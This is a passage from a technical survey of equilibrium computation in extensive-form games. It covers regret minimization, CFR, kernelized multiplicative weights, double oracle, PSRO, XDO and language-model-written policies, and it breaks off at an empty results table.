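Swap regret also matters for an agent with no mediator, because low ordinary regret gives it little protection in general-sum games. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, recall that in a single-buyer auction, a seller that knows the buyer bids with a standard learning algorithm can manipulate it into giving up its entire gain from trade. In a payoff table, low swap regret protects an agent from such manipulation. Over many rounds, its opponent can gain no more than it would by announcing a strategy first and letting a rational player respond.

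For games with several moves, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues propose profile swap regret, a measure that is easier to keep low. It depends only on the products of the two players' sequence weights, averaged over all rounds. We split this average into pairs of strategies, add up how much the learner would gain by best-responding in each pair, and choose the split that makes the total smallest. They prove that an algorithm resists manipulation exactly when its profile swap regret per round goes to zero, and construct polynomial-time algorithms that achieve this. An algorithm can guarantee that profile swap regret stays low, even though calculating it for a given record of play is NP-hard.

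Agents that learn in this way can reach outcomes that no mediator could bring about. Each agent's behaviour makes sense under some mediator's recommendations, but there may be no single mediator whose recommendations make sense of all the agents' behaviour. This does not happen in games written as payoff tables.

### Which concepts survive the move to the tree

We can now separate the difficulty caused by the representation from the difficulty caused by the equilibrium concept by measuring how the time to solve the same problem grows with the size of the payoff table and with the size of the game tree.

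| What we want to find | Given the payoff table | Given the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium, two-player zero-sum | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Nash equilibrium, two-player general-sum | PPAD-complete | PPAD-complete |
| A coarse correlated equilibrium | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| An extensive-form or linear correlated equilibrium | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| A normal-form correlated equilibrium | Polynomial | Polynomial for a fixed error, otherwise open |
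| The best normal-form correlated equilibrium | Polynomial | NP-hard |

Only the problems in the last two rows become harder when the game is given as a tree instead of a table of complete plans. The table of plans is exponentially larger than the tree, so an algorithm that takes polynomial time in the size of that table may take exponential time in the size of the tree. General-sum Nash equilibria are hard to compute in either form, and so are stricter versions such as normal-form perfect equilibria, since each of these is also a Nash equilibrium.

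For general-sum games with several players, the coarse, extensive-form and linear correlated equilibria are the ones we can find with a reasonable amount of computation. In two-player zero-sum games, even the weakest of these, the coarse correlated equilibrium, gives both players exactly their minimax values, and their average strategies form a Nash equilibrium. This follows because each player earns at least as much as it would by best responding to the opponent's average strategy, and the payoffs add up to zero.

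## Can normal-form algorithms run without writing out the table?

Players can reach a coarse correlated equilibrium, or a Nash equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game, by playing repeatedly and learning from the results. For large games this is more practical than linear programming, which needs too much memory and time per step (Fan, Kroer and Farina, *On the Optimality of Dilated Entropy and Lower Bounds for Online Learning*, 2024). But the standard learning algorithms for payoff tables keep one number for every plan, and a game can have 10^307 plans. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) called it impractical to run such algorithms on the normal form of a game tree. *Kernelized Multiplicative Weights for 0/1-Polyhedral Games* (Farina, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gave a practical way to do it.

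### Why low regret leads to equilibrium

In the notation used for swap regret, a learner's ordinary regret, its shortfall against the best single plan, is

average regret = max over plans p of (1/T) × sum over rounds t of [uₜ(p) − uₜ(xₜ)]

In a two-player zero-sum game, player 1's average regret is the payoff of a best response to player 2's average strategy, minus what player 1 earned per round. The two players' average regrets add up to the NashConv of their average strategies, because their earnings cancel. So if each player's average regret is at most 0.01, NashConv is at most 0.02. Neither player can then gain more than 0.02 by switching from its average strategy, and exploitability, which is half of NashConv, is at most 0.01.

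We have to average the players' realization plans, not their move probabilities. Suppose a seller with cost 0 always asks 80 in one game and never repeats that price after a refusal. In the next game, it asks 80 with probability 0.2 and always repeats it after a refusal. The average weight of "80" is 0.6 and the average weight of "80, then 80" is 0.1, so the average strategy repeats the price after a refusal with probability 0.1/0.6 = 1/6. Averaging the move probabilities would give 1/2.

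In other games, low regret leads to a coarse correlated equilibrium. A mediator can pick one of the past rounds at random and tell every player to use its strategy from that round. A player that opts out and follows a fixed plan instead gains at most its average regret.

### Multiplicative weights

The multiplicative weights algorithm starts by giving each plan a weight of 1. After every round, it multiplies each plan's weight by e^(η × payoff), where the payoff is what the plan would have earned in that round and η is a small learning rate. In the next round, the player draws a plan with probability proportional to its weight.

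To see how fast regret falls, suppose there are N plans and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The total weight starts at N. If the best plan would have earned G over T rounds, its weight alone ends at e^(ηG), so the total ends at no less than that. In a round where the learner's expected payoff is g, the total grows by a factor of at most e^(ηg + η²/8). If these expected payoffs add up to L, the total ends at no more than N × e^(ηL + η²T/8). Taking logarithms gives

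G − L ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

With the best choice of η, average regret is at most √(ln N / 2T).

The number of rounds needed depends only on the logarithm of the number of plans, N. An average regret of 0.01 takes 5,000 × ln N rounds. A player with A moves at each of K information sets has N = A^K plans, so ln N = K ln A, and the number of rounds grows in proportion to the number of information sets.

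| Player | Merged plans | ln N | Rounds for regret 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player, 3-card Kuhn poker | 27 | 3.3 | 16,500 |
| First player, 13-card Kuhn poker | 1,594,323 | 14.3 | 71,400 |
| Second player, 13-card Kuhn poker | 67,108,864 | 18.0 | 90,100 |
| Buyer with 100 values and a fixed price | about 1.3 × 10^30 | 69.3 | 347,000 |
| Either player, 10-round Prisoner's Dilemma | about 9 × 10^307 | 709 | 3.5 million |

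These figures assume payoffs rescaled to between 0 and 1. Payoffs in Kuhn poker run from −2 to 2, so reaching a regret of 0.01 units per hand would take 16 times as many rounds.

No learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor against an arbitrary opponent. *Tropical Gaussian Anticoncentration* (Soleymani, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves that some sequence of random payoffs gives every learner a total regret of at least a constant times √(T ln N). The proof is difficult because plans in a tree share moves, so their payoffs are correlated. If the payoffs were independent, the result would follow easily, because the highest of N random totals would exceed the average by about √(T ln N).

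A rough calculation shows why the result still holds in 13-card Kuhn poker. Suppose each of T rounds deals the first player one random card and gives each of the player's three options a random payoff. Each card comes up about T/13 times, and the option that happens to do best with that card beats the average by about √(T/13 × ln 3). Over 13 cards, these gains add up to √(13T ln 3), which equals √(T ln N) for N = 3^13. The theorem applies only when T is at least on the order of (ln N)^14, or about 10^16 rounds for this game, ignoring constants.

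### Adding up the weights of all the plans

The bound limits the number of rounds but not the work in each one. A direct implementation would update 1.6 million weights per round for the first player in 13-card Kuhn poker and 9 × 10^307 for a player in the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma.

Farina and colleagues avoid this by using the structure of the weights. A plan's payoff is the sum of the payoffs of its sequences, and the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. The weight of a plan is therefore a product of numbers, one for each of its sequences:

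w(sequence) = e^(η × total payoff of the sequence so far)

In Kuhn poker, the first player's three options with a card have a combined weight of

w(bet) + w(pass) × (w(give up) + w(match))

A complete plan picks one option for each card, and its weight is the product of those options' weights. The total weight of all 3^13 plans is the product of 13 such expressions, one per card, because multiplying them out gives each plan's weight exactly once. We can calculate the total with 26 additions and 25 multiplications instead of adding up 1,594,323 terms.

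The probability that the first player bets with a given card is w(bet) divided by that card's expression. The other 12 expressions cancel because they are factors of both the total for plans that bet with this card and the total for all plans. If the player passes and then faces a bet, the probability of matching it is w(match) / (w(give up) + w(match)).

For example, suppose the first player in the three-card game learns for 18 rounds against the second player's optimal plan. When the first player holds the 2, the payoffs we worked out for the linear program give totals of −3 for betting, 2 for passing when the second player also passes, −4 for giving up and −4 for matching. If η is 0.5, the four weights are 0.223, 2.718, 0.135 and 0.135. The card's expression is 0.223 + 2.718 × 0.271, or about 0.96, so the player bets with probability 0.23. If it passes and faces a bet, it matches half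 the time. Updating all 27 plans in the table would give the same probabilities.

The total for a larger tree follows the rule for counting merged plans, which is to add at the player's decisions and multiply where the player observes something. If every weight is 1, the total is the number of merged plans. One sweep from the end of the player's tree gives the subtotals, and another from the start gives the move probabilities. Farina and colleagues prove that the computation per round is proportional to the player's number of sequences, which is 53 for the first player in the 13-card game. They call the method kernelized because, in machine learning, a kernel is a function that computes this kind of sum without listing its terms.

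The same algorithm can also be described without referring to complete plans. According to Fan and colleagues, Bai and co-authors showed that it produces exactly the same strategies as a version of mirror descent on the sequence form. Mirror descent improves a strategy in small steps, with a penalty for moving far from the current one. In this version, the penalty comes from the entropy (a measure of randomness) of the player's choice at each information set, weighted by the probability that the player's own moves lead there.

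### The optimistic version and its conditions

Farina and colleagues apply the same method to optimistic multiplicative weights, which counts the latest round's payoffs a second time as a forecast of the next round's. The forecast is nearly right if the other players change their strategies slowly, as they do when they all use this algorithm. If every player uses it with a small enough constant learning rate, each player's total regret over T rounds grows no faster than (log T)^4.

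In two-player zero-sum games, the sum of the players' regrets stays below a fixed limit, so exploitability after T rounds falls in proportion to 1/T instead of 1/√T. For 13-card Kuhn poker, the bound guarantees an exploitability of 0.01 after about 5,100 rounds. The ordinary version needs about 90,100 rounds to bring both players' regrets down to 0.01.

These results are about average strategies, but it would be more convenient to use the latest strategy and discard the rest. For two-player zero-sum games, Farina and colleagues show that the latest strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium under a suitable schedule of learning rates. With a constant learning rate of at most 1/8, they converge exponentially fast, but the proof requires the normal form to have only one equilibrium.

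Kuhn poker does not meet that condition. The first player has several optimal realization plans. In the three-card game, the second player can also use either separate random draws or a single draw to decide whether to bluff with the 1 and whether to match a bet with the 2. Both methods produce the same play, but they are different mixed strategies in the normal form, which therefore has infinitely many equilibria.

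Even when a game has a unique equilibrium, the latest strategies can converge to it very slowly. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* (Cai, Kroer and colleagues, 2024) proves that for any number of rounds, there is a game with two moves per player in which the latest strategies are still far from equilibrium after that many rounds. *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to equilibria that give some move a very small probability δ. It proves that in games whose only equilibrium uses every move, the number of rounds needed can grow roughly as e^(1/δ). Ignoring constants, that is about 22,000 rounds for δ = 0.1 and 3 × 10^43 for δ = 0.01.

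This limitation is serious in the normal form of a large tree, because an equilibrium that uses all N plans must give at least one of them a probability of 1/N or less. The average strategies do not have this problem, and *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) confirms that they still approach equilibrium at a rate of 1/T.

### Keeping regret at each information set

Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which Zinkevich and colleagues proposed in 2007, keeps a running total of regret for each move at each information set instead of using complete plans. In every round, it adds the difference between what the move would have earned and what the current strategy earned from that point, weighted by the probability that chance and the other players make the moves leading there. The weight does not include the player's own probability of going there.

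For the next round, CFR uses a rule called regret matching:

probability of a move = positive regret of the move / sum of positive regrets at the information set

If three moves have total regrets of 6, 2 and −3, the player chooses them with probabilities 3/4, 1/4 and 0. If no move has positive regret, the player chooses each with equal probability.

CFR adjusts each information set separately, but it avoids the agent form's weakness when a player needs to change two moves at once. In the stop-or-continue game, suppose player 1 stops but has S as its later move, and player 2 chooses l with probability 0.6. S would earn 2.4 and T would earn 3.2, so the regret for T grows by 0.8 each round, even though player 1 never reaches that move. Player 1 therefore switches its later move to T. Continuing is then worth 3.2, more than the 3 from stopping, so regret for continuing builds up until player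 1 changes its first move as well.

Zinkevich and colleagues prove that a player's overall regret is at most the sum of the positive regrets at its information sets. If the regret at every information set goes to zero, so does the regret for complete plans, even though the algorithm never evaluates a complete plan.

The table below gives the bounds that Farina and colleagues compare, with constants omitted. M is the largest number of sequences in a single plan, A is the largest number of moves at an information set, and m is the number of players.

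| Algorithm | Bound on a player's total regret | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| CFR with regret matching | M × √(A × T) | Against any opponents |
| CFR with multiplicative weights at each information set | M × √(T × ln A) | Against any opponents |
| Kernelized multiplicative weights | √(M × T × ln A) | Against any opponents |
| Kernelized optimistic multiplicative weights | m × M × ln A × (log T)^4 | If all players use it |

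The methods in the second and third rows use the same update, so the improvement from M to √M comes from applying it to complete plans. In the kernel method, the weight of passing includes the total weight of everything the player could do afterwards. CFR instead values passing by what the current strategy earned afterwards, and that strategy may have been poor.

For the first player in 13-card Kuhn poker, the general CFR bound guarantees a regret of at most 0.01 after 13.5 million rounds, compared with 71,400 for multiplicative weights. Both bounds allow for an adversary that picks the card in each round. In a fair deal, each card has a probability of only 1/13, which reduces the possible regret at its information sets by a factor of 13. The CFR requirement then falls to 80,000 rounds, regardless of the number of cards. The requirement for multiplicative weights falls to about 5,500 rounds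 if we raise its learning rate to match.

Farina and colleagues tested the optimistic kernel method against two versions of CFR on three- and four-player Kuhn poker and Leduc poker, a small game with two rounds of betting. The kernel method's regret levelled off, while CFR's kept growing. But the kernel method did not settle in three-player Leduc poker at the highest of the four learning rates tested. Fan and colleagues note that CFR variants have weaker guarantees but are still widely used because they perform better in practice.

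CFR also worked early on at a scale far beyond these test games. Zinkevich and colleagues applied it to a simplified version of two-player limit Texas hold'em that grouped similar hands together. This version had about 1.65 × 10^12 points and 57 million information sets. After two billion rounds, which took less than 14 days on four processors, a best response within the simplified game could win only 0.0022 of a small bet per hand against the resulting strategy, compared with 0.75 against a player that always folds.

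### Equilibria that use few plans

Players also need far fewer plans than the table contains. Koller and Megiddo (1996) proved in *Finding mixed strategies with small supports in extensive form games* that every mixed strategy has an equivalent one in which the number of plans used is at most the size of the game tree.

In three-card Kuhn poker, for example, the second player's optimal strategy is to bluff with the 1 and match a bet with the 2, each with probability 1/3. If the player makes these two decisions separately, the strategy mixes four complete plans, with probabilities of 1/9, 2/9, 2/9 and 4/9. The player can get the same result with two plans, by doing both with probability 1/3 and neither with probability 2/3.

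The general result holds because any point in a polytope with d dimensions is a weighted average of at most d + 1 corners. In 13-card Kuhn poker, the first player's realization plan has 53 weights and 27 equations, so the polytope has 26 dimensions. Any strategy, including that of a trained network with full memory, is therefore equivalent to a mixture of at most 27 of the 1,594,323 plans.

We can find such a mixture by picking a plan whose sequences all have positive weight and subtracting as much of it as possible, which brings at least one weight to zero. We then repeat this with what is left. Koller and Megiddo show that one can build a small mixture from a behaviour strategy in polynomial time. With imperfect recall, finding one from a given set of sequence weights is NP-hard.

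Lipton, Markakis and Mehta (2003), in *Playing Large Games using Simple Strategies*, obtained a different result for payoff tables, whether or not they come from a tree. If each player has n plans and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, there is always a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain more than ε, and in which each player draws uniformly from a list of about

12 ln n / ε²

plans, possibly with repeats. For 13-card Kuhn poker and ε = 0.1, this gives lists of about 21,600 plans, many more than the 27 that the first player needs for an exact equilibrium. The theorem is more useful for tables that do not come from a small tree.

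The proof that a short list exists starts with an exact Nash equilibrium, so it doesn't help us find an equilibrium in the first place. It draws plans at random from each player's equilibrium strategy. With enough draws, the sample gives nearly the same payoffs as the full strategy against all n alternatives at once, so at least one suitable list must exist.

Without one, we would have to search through the possible lists. For a table with only 100 plans per player and ε = 0.1, each list has about 5,500 entries, and there are roughly 10^430 pairs of lists. With n plans per player and a fixed ε, the search takes about n^(ln n) steps. This grows more slowly than an exponential in n but faster than any polynomial, and n may itself be exponential in the size of the tree.

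*Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (Rubinstein, 2016) shows that for some fixed ε, no algorithm can do much better in general-sum games, assuming that the hardest problems in PPAD take close to exponential time. Two-player zero-sum games avoid this difficulty because we can solve the sequence form first and then reduce the solution to a few plans.

Coarse correlated equilibria raise a related problem. Learning produces one as a list of strategy combinations, one for each round. If the strategies are large neural networks, storing them all can take too much memory, so a short list would be useful. Anagnostides, Kalavasis and colleagues (2023) show in *On the Complexity of Computing Sparse Equilibria and Lower Bounds* that, under the same assumption, short lists can be hard to find in game trees with three or more players. If the work per round is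 polynomial, players may need about 2^√(log₂ s) rounds to bring average regret below a certain constant, where s is the size of the tree. This is only about 22 rounds for a tree with a million points, but it grows faster than any power of log s.

### What each round still requires

All these learning methods require the payoff that each sequence or move would have earned in the current round, which depends on how chance and the other players act throughout the tree. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) explains that CFR can compute all its values and updates in one pass over the tree. The kernel method also needs a pass to compute the sequences' payoffs before updating their weights. Double oracle methods, which build a small table one best response at a time, need a pass for each exact best response.

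For 13-card Kuhn poker, 71,400 passes over 1,405 points make about 100 million visits, which a computer can complete in seconds. For the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, 3.5 million passes over two million points make more than seven trillion visits.

Sampling reduces the work in each round. In their hold'em experiment, Zinkevich and colleagues drew the cards at random in each round and updated only the part of the tree that those cards could lead to. This reduced the number of points visited per round from about 1.65 trillion to 18,496. Sampling requires more rounds, but the total work still falls. After 200 million rounds, the program had visited each point fewer than 2.5 times on average, and its strategy was already exploitable by less than 0.013 of a small bet per hand.

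The program still had to store a number for every move at 57 million information sets. Full limit hold'em has about 3 × 10^14 information sets. In the example with 1,000 possible messages, the agent that sends the tenth message has 10^27 information sets for that message alone. A learner that sampled such conversations would almost never reach the same information set twice, so it would need to generalise from one conversation to others, for instance with a neural network.

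## Can a small table of trained policies stand in for the whole game?

Researchers can treat a whole trained network as a single row of a table, instead of storing a number for every move at every information set. They take a few trained policies, play every combination of them against each other, and record the average payoffs. The result is an empirical game, a normal form with perhaps ten rows instead of 10^307. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) traces the method to studies of bidding and pricing agents from around 2000. It is now the most common way to apply the normal form to AI agents.

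### What the table costs

A game with k roles and m policies for each role needs m^k cells. Ten policies in five roles need 100,000. If the roles are interchangeable, all that matters is how many players use each policy, and the number of cells falls to

(m + k − 1)! / (k! × (m − 1)!)

which is 2,002 for ten policies and five roles. Adding an eleventh policy to every role requires another 61,051 cells, or 1,001 if the roles are interchangeable.

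Each cell is an average over repeated plays, because the agents and the environment may both randomise. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, playing each combination of policies 10,000 times keeps the standard error of each cell at 0.005 or less. The full five-role table then takes a billion plays, and the symmetric one about 20 million.

Checking a proposed equilibrium takes much less work than filling in the table. If each of the five players uses a single policy, we need the payoffs for that combination and for the 45 others in which one player switches to another listed policy. If players mix several policies, the check needs more cells.

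### What an equilibrium of the table guarantees

Wellman and colleagues illustrate the method with three bidders who compete for three items in successive auctions. Each bidder offers a fixed fraction of what the next item would add to the value of its collection. The table covers three policies, with fractions of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and they ran 10,000 simulations for each combination. These are one bidder's average payoffs when the other two use the same fraction.

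| Bidder's fraction | Others bid 0.3 | Others bid 0.5 | Others bid 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.3** | 51.5 | 36.9 | 28.0 |
| **0.5** | 44.2 | 36.8 | 29.9 |
| **0.7** | 28.9 | 25.6 | 22.0 |

In the only equilibrium, all three bidders bid 0.3, and none gains by switching to 0.5 or 0.7. Wellman and colleagues also simulated a fraction of 0.4. A bidder using it against two bidders at 0.3 earned 50.5, which was not enough to make switching worthwhile. But the table provides no evidence about a fraction of 0.2, or about a bidder that saves money for later auctions. The result also depends on the number of players. With five bidders, switching from 0.3 to 0.5 raises a bidder's payoff from 37.6 to 39.2.

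Sampling error weakens the guarantee slightly. If every estimated payoff is within δ of the true average, a player at an equilibrium of the table may gain up to 2δ by switching to another listed policy.

Missing policies can matter much more. Suppose a table for the two-round bargaining game contains the two sellers from the earlier example, but only the buyer that accepts any price below its value. In equilibrium, the seller asks 80 and then 50, and the payoffs are 42.5 for the seller and 12.5 for the buyer. A buyer that refused 80 would double its payoff to 25, but it isn't in the table. If we add it, the seller asks 50 at once in every equilibrium and both sides average 30. The full game has an equilibrium in which the seller always asks for 80, but the larger table still misses it because neither of its sellers does that.

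One partial check is to remove policies and see whether the results change. *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* (2020) discarded a random half of the policies in each of its empirical games. The overall statistics changed little, although some results were sensitive to the removal in games with many cycles, where policy A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. This test can't show how a policy that nobody has trained would affect the results.

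### Double oracle: adding what is missing

A better approach is to search for the missing policies. In 2003 Brendan McMahan, Geoffrey Gordon and Avrim Blum published the double oracle algorithm for two-player zero-sum games, in which an oracle is a procedure that computes a best response. It starts with one plan per player and repeats three steps:

1. Find an equilibrium of the table of plans listed so far.
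2. For each player, compute a best response to the opponent's equilibrium strategy, choosing from all the plans in the full game.
3. Add the best responses to the table.

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose both players start with rock. The best response is paper, so both add it. Paper beats rock, so both play paper in the equilibrium of the new table. The best response to paper is scissors, so both add that too. With all three moves in the table, each player uses each move a third of the time in equilibrium. No plan earns more than 0 on average against that mix, so the algorithm stops.

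The stopping test provides a guarantee that an ordinary empirical game lacks. *CAP-DO* (2026), which applies the method to families of related games, explains that if both players' best responses in the full game are already in the table, the table's equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the full game. Even before the test is met, the payoffs of the best responses give upper and lower bounds on the game's value in every round, as Bošanský, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2014) point out in *An Exact Double-Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information*.

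The final table can be small because an equilibrium may need very few plans, as in 13-card Kuhn poker. McMahan and his co-authors tested their algorithm on a game in which an evader tries to cross an area undetected by sensors. The algorithm cut the computing time from several hours to tens of seconds.

Each round except the last adds at least one new plan, so the algorithm always stops. But the upper limit on rounds is the total number of plans, about 69 million for 13-card Kuhn poker. Bošanský and colleagues say the algorithm rarely needs all the plans in practice.

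### PSRO: training the best responses

For most AI agents, nobody can compute an exact best response. In 2017 a team at DeepMind introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which use reinforcement learning to approximate one. For each player, PSRO trains a new network against opponents drawn from the current equilibrium mixture. It then plays the new networks against the old ones to fill in the new cells of the payoff table, finds an equilibrium of the larger table, and trains again. Researchers can also choose the mixture by a rule other than equilibrium, which is useful in games with more than two players or general-sum payoffs.

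The guarantee is weaker than for double oracle, because a training run can fail to find an improvement that exists. *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026) uses an approximate oracle for one side, so it describes its result as an approximate empirical equilibrium. It adds that such algorithms usually stop when the equilibrium payoff changes by less than some threshold between rounds. This rule is practical, but a better response may still exist when the algorithm stops.

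Variants of PSRO have nevertheless done well in StarCraft and in Barrage, a short version of the board game Stratego. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) reports that tens or hundreds of rounds are typically enough, even in games with far too many states to list.

### Two games of rock-paper-scissors

PSRO still mixes complete plans, which can make it slow. In *XDO*, McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2021) illustrate this with a game in which player 1 picks one of two rock-paper-scissors games. Both players see the choice, then move at the same time. Player 1 has six plans, because it picks one game and one move. Player 2 has nine, because it needs a move for each game.

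Player 2 needs only three of these plans in equilibrium: rock in both games, paper in both, and scissors in both, each with probability 1/3. Yet when McAleer and colleagues ran PSRO 150 times with exact best responses and random starting plans, it added all six of player 1's plans in every run and all nine of player 2's in 122 runs.

An incomplete list can fail even if it contains every move. Suppose player 2 has found these four plans:

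| Plan | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | Rock | Rock |
| **B** | Paper | Rock |
| **C** | Scissors | Paper |
| **D** | Scissors | Scissors |

To play each move a third of the time in the first game, player 2 has to use plans A and B with probability 1/3 each. But then it plays rock two thirds of the time in the second game, and player 1 can exploit this by choosing that game and playing paper. Player 2 draws one plan for both games, so it can't fix its play in the second without making its moves in the first unequally likely. If player 1 can choose from k games, player 2 has 3^k plans.

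### How many rounds can double oracle take?

In the two-game example, PSRO was still quick because it added at most nine plans for player 2. But Zhang and Sandholm proved that the number of rounds can grow exponentially with the size of a game's description. They also showed that the result depends on how the algorithm breaks ties when a table has several equilibria or a player has several best responses.

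The main example is a game in which two players each pick a number from 0 to n − 1. The higher number wins 1, or 2 if it is higher by exactly one. In the only equilibrium, both players pick the highest number. The best response to a list of small numbers is never more than one above the largest number on the list, so double oracle can raise that largest number by only one each round. The best response is unique in every round, so the way ties are broken makes no difference. If the starting numbers are random, double oracle needs a number of rounds proportional to n on average.

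Players can write such a number as k binary digits, one at a time, which gives n = 2^k. A program can track who is ahead with a number of states proportional to k, so a game with 20 digits has a short description but takes on the order of a million rounds. Its tree, however, has 4^20 endings, or about a trillion. The number of rounds therefore grows exponentially with the size of the short description, but not with the size of the tree.

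For games given as trees, the proofs need less favourable assumptions. In each of the following cases, double oracle takes about 2^k rounds, even though the game's description grows only polynomially with k and some equilibrium uses at most two plans per player.

| Type of game | Starting plans | Equilibrium of each table | Best responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum, compact description, hidden states | Random | Unique | Unique |
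| Zero-sum, compact description, visible states | Random | Unique | Worst choice |
| General-sum tree | Worst choice | Worst choice | Any choice |
| Zero-sum tree | Worst choice | Worst choice | Worst choice |

In the zero-sum tree, chance picks one of k situations, both players see it, and each chooses 0 or 1. In the first situation, player 1 wins if the choices match. In the others, choosing 1 guarantees player 1 a win. If player 1 does so, player 2's choices in those situations make no difference, so player 2 has an enormous number of equally good responses. With the worst tie-breaking, the algorithm adds these one by one. For 30 situations, the tree has only 211 points, but the algorithm can take more than 500 million rounds.

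Adding a best response only if it improves the player's payoff by some minimum amount prevents this. Zhang and Sandholm note that this change rules out their zero-sum tree example but none of the other three. They leave open whether it guarantees a polynomial number of rounds in every zero-sum tree, and whether double oracle can take exponentially long in such trees when tie-breaking is less adversarial.

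Other researchers have tried to make better use of each round. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) generates extra candidates and selects among them. In one game, with exact best responses, this can reduce the expected number of rounds to about 2 + 2S, where S is the number of plans in the equilibrium. *Virtual Double Oracle* (2026) solves each table faster by reconstructing the multiplicative weights of new plans from past rounds. It doesn't change how the best responses are found, which is the step that takes the most computation when they are neural networks.

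### Mixing at every information set

The alternative is to break a policy into parts. Bošanský and colleagues did this in 2014 by combining double oracle with the sequence form. Their algorithm adds sequences instead of complete plans and solves each restricted game with the sequence-form linear program.

This requires a way to handle gaps in the restricted game. Suppose the second player in Kuhn poker may bet after a pass, but the first player's list doesn't yet include an answer to a bet. The algorithm gives each player a default move at every information set, such as giving up. It temporarily ends the game at the gap and assigns the payoff that would result if the player to move followed its defaults and the opponent responded as well as possible. Here, the first player loses 1. A temporary payoff never overstates a position's value to the player to move.

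Bošanský and colleagues tested the algorithm on a border patrol game, a version of tic-tac-toe with hidden moves, and simplified poker. The algorithm used much less memory than the full linear program, even when the equilibrium needed many sequences, and was also much faster when the equilibrium needed few.

Extensive-form double oracle (XDO), which McAleer and colleagues proposed in 2021, adds moves faster. After each best response, a player can use any move that at least one listed plan makes at the same information set. CFR then finds an approximate equilibrium of this restricted tree. The four plans in the table above already let player 2 choose any move in each game independently of the other, so XDO needs no more plans for player 2.

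Each round of XDO except the last must add a new move somewhere, so the number of rounds is at most the players' total number of information sets, counting the ends of the game as well. The corresponding bound for PSRO is the number of complete plans. In one family of games, chance picks one of k matching games with n moves each, and XDO stops after 2n rounds however large k is. With ten games of three moves each, XDO stops after 6 rounds, while the best known bound for PSRO is 118,098 rounds.

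In Leduc poker, PSRO was still more exploitable after 150 rounds than XDO was after 7. XDO also has a version for neural networks, in which a player chooses which of its trained policies to use at each move. This version beat PSRO too, but by a smaller margin, because solving the restricted game took a large share of the training experience.

### The cost of each round

Needing few rounds doesn't help much if each round takes a lot of computation. Tang, Dinh and colleagues (2023), in *Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle for Extensive-Form Games*, analyse a version of XDO that solves each restricted game to half the error allowed for the previous one. CFR's error bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of iterations, so halving the error takes about four times as many. After 20 halvings, the number of iterations required has grown by a factor of 4^20, or about 1.1 trillion.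 There can be as many rounds as information sets, so the total computation can grow exponentially with the number of information sets even though the number of rounds does not.

Tang and colleagues avoid this with periodic double oracle, which looks for new best responses at fixed intervals, for example after every 50 iterations of CFR, whether or not the restricted game is nearly solved. They prove that the computation it needs is polynomial in the number of information sets. In their tests, it reached low exploitability much faster than XDO in Leduc poker and in a sequential version of Colonel Blotto, a game about dividing forces between battlefields. It did about as well as a leading version of CFR in Leduc poker, and much better in a version with duplicate moves, which double oracle methods can mostly ignore.

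XDO and periodic double oracle are exact only if the program can find best responses and solve restricted games on the tree. The restricted tree can also grow until it is as large as the original.

### Keeping part of the tree

An empirical game can keep part of the game tree. *Exploiting Extensive-Form Structure in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2023) compared tables with small trees built from the same number of simulations. Including even one chance event in the model greatly reduced the error in the estimated payoffs.

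In *Policy Abstraction and Nash Refinement in Tree-Exploiting PSRO*, Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2025) build a small tree whose branches are trained policies. When a player reaches an information set in this tree, it picks a policy, which makes all its moves until the player reaches another of the tree's information sets. The policy still receives the full history from the simulator, so the tree can leave out most of the details.

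Their main test is a bargaining game in which two agents with private values divide a pool of items over up to five rounds. Each agent also has a private outside offer, which it gets if the negotiation fails, and can reveal whether this offer is high or low.

Adding every new policy at every information set would have grown the tree to 3,000 or 4,000 information sets after five rounds of training, so the method adds each new policy at only M information sets per player, favouring those where it brings the largest expected gain. Even with M = 1, the method came closer to equilibrium than PSRO with an ordinary table. Values of 4 and 8 worked best, because larger values spread a fixed number of simulations over too many paths in the tree.

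The tree also makes it possible to train against subgame perfect equilibria, a stricter kind of equilibrium that must hold in every part of the tree that forms a game of its own. This rules out empty threats, which a player would not want to carry out. For M = 4 and M = 8, training against these equilibria reduced regret faster than training against ordinary Nash equilibria. Konicki and colleagues suggest that strategies with empty threats may be easy to exploit in the full game, and so may be poor targets for new policies.

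### Policies written as code

A best response can be a program instead of a neural network. In 2025 Yoram Bachrach and colleagues introduced a version of PSRO in which a language model writes each new policy as code. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea. Google's 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Pro is given the rules of the game and either the source code or a description of the opponents in the current equilibrium. It writes a program to beat them, which becomes a new row in the table.

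They tried three ways of producing each program. The simplest used the model's first attempt. In the second, the model saw the results of its program and could revise the program up to ten times. The third used AlphaEvolve, which generates many variants of a program and keeps improving the best ones. Each run lasted 20 rounds.

One test was 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against 43 programs from past competitions. The other was 100 hands of Leduc poker against three opponents: one that plays a near-equilibrium strategy computed with CFR, one that always calls and one that folds whenever it can. The table shows the average score per match and the average loss to the opponent that did best against the agent.

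| Method | Rock-paper-scissors: average | Worst loss | Leduc poker: average | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
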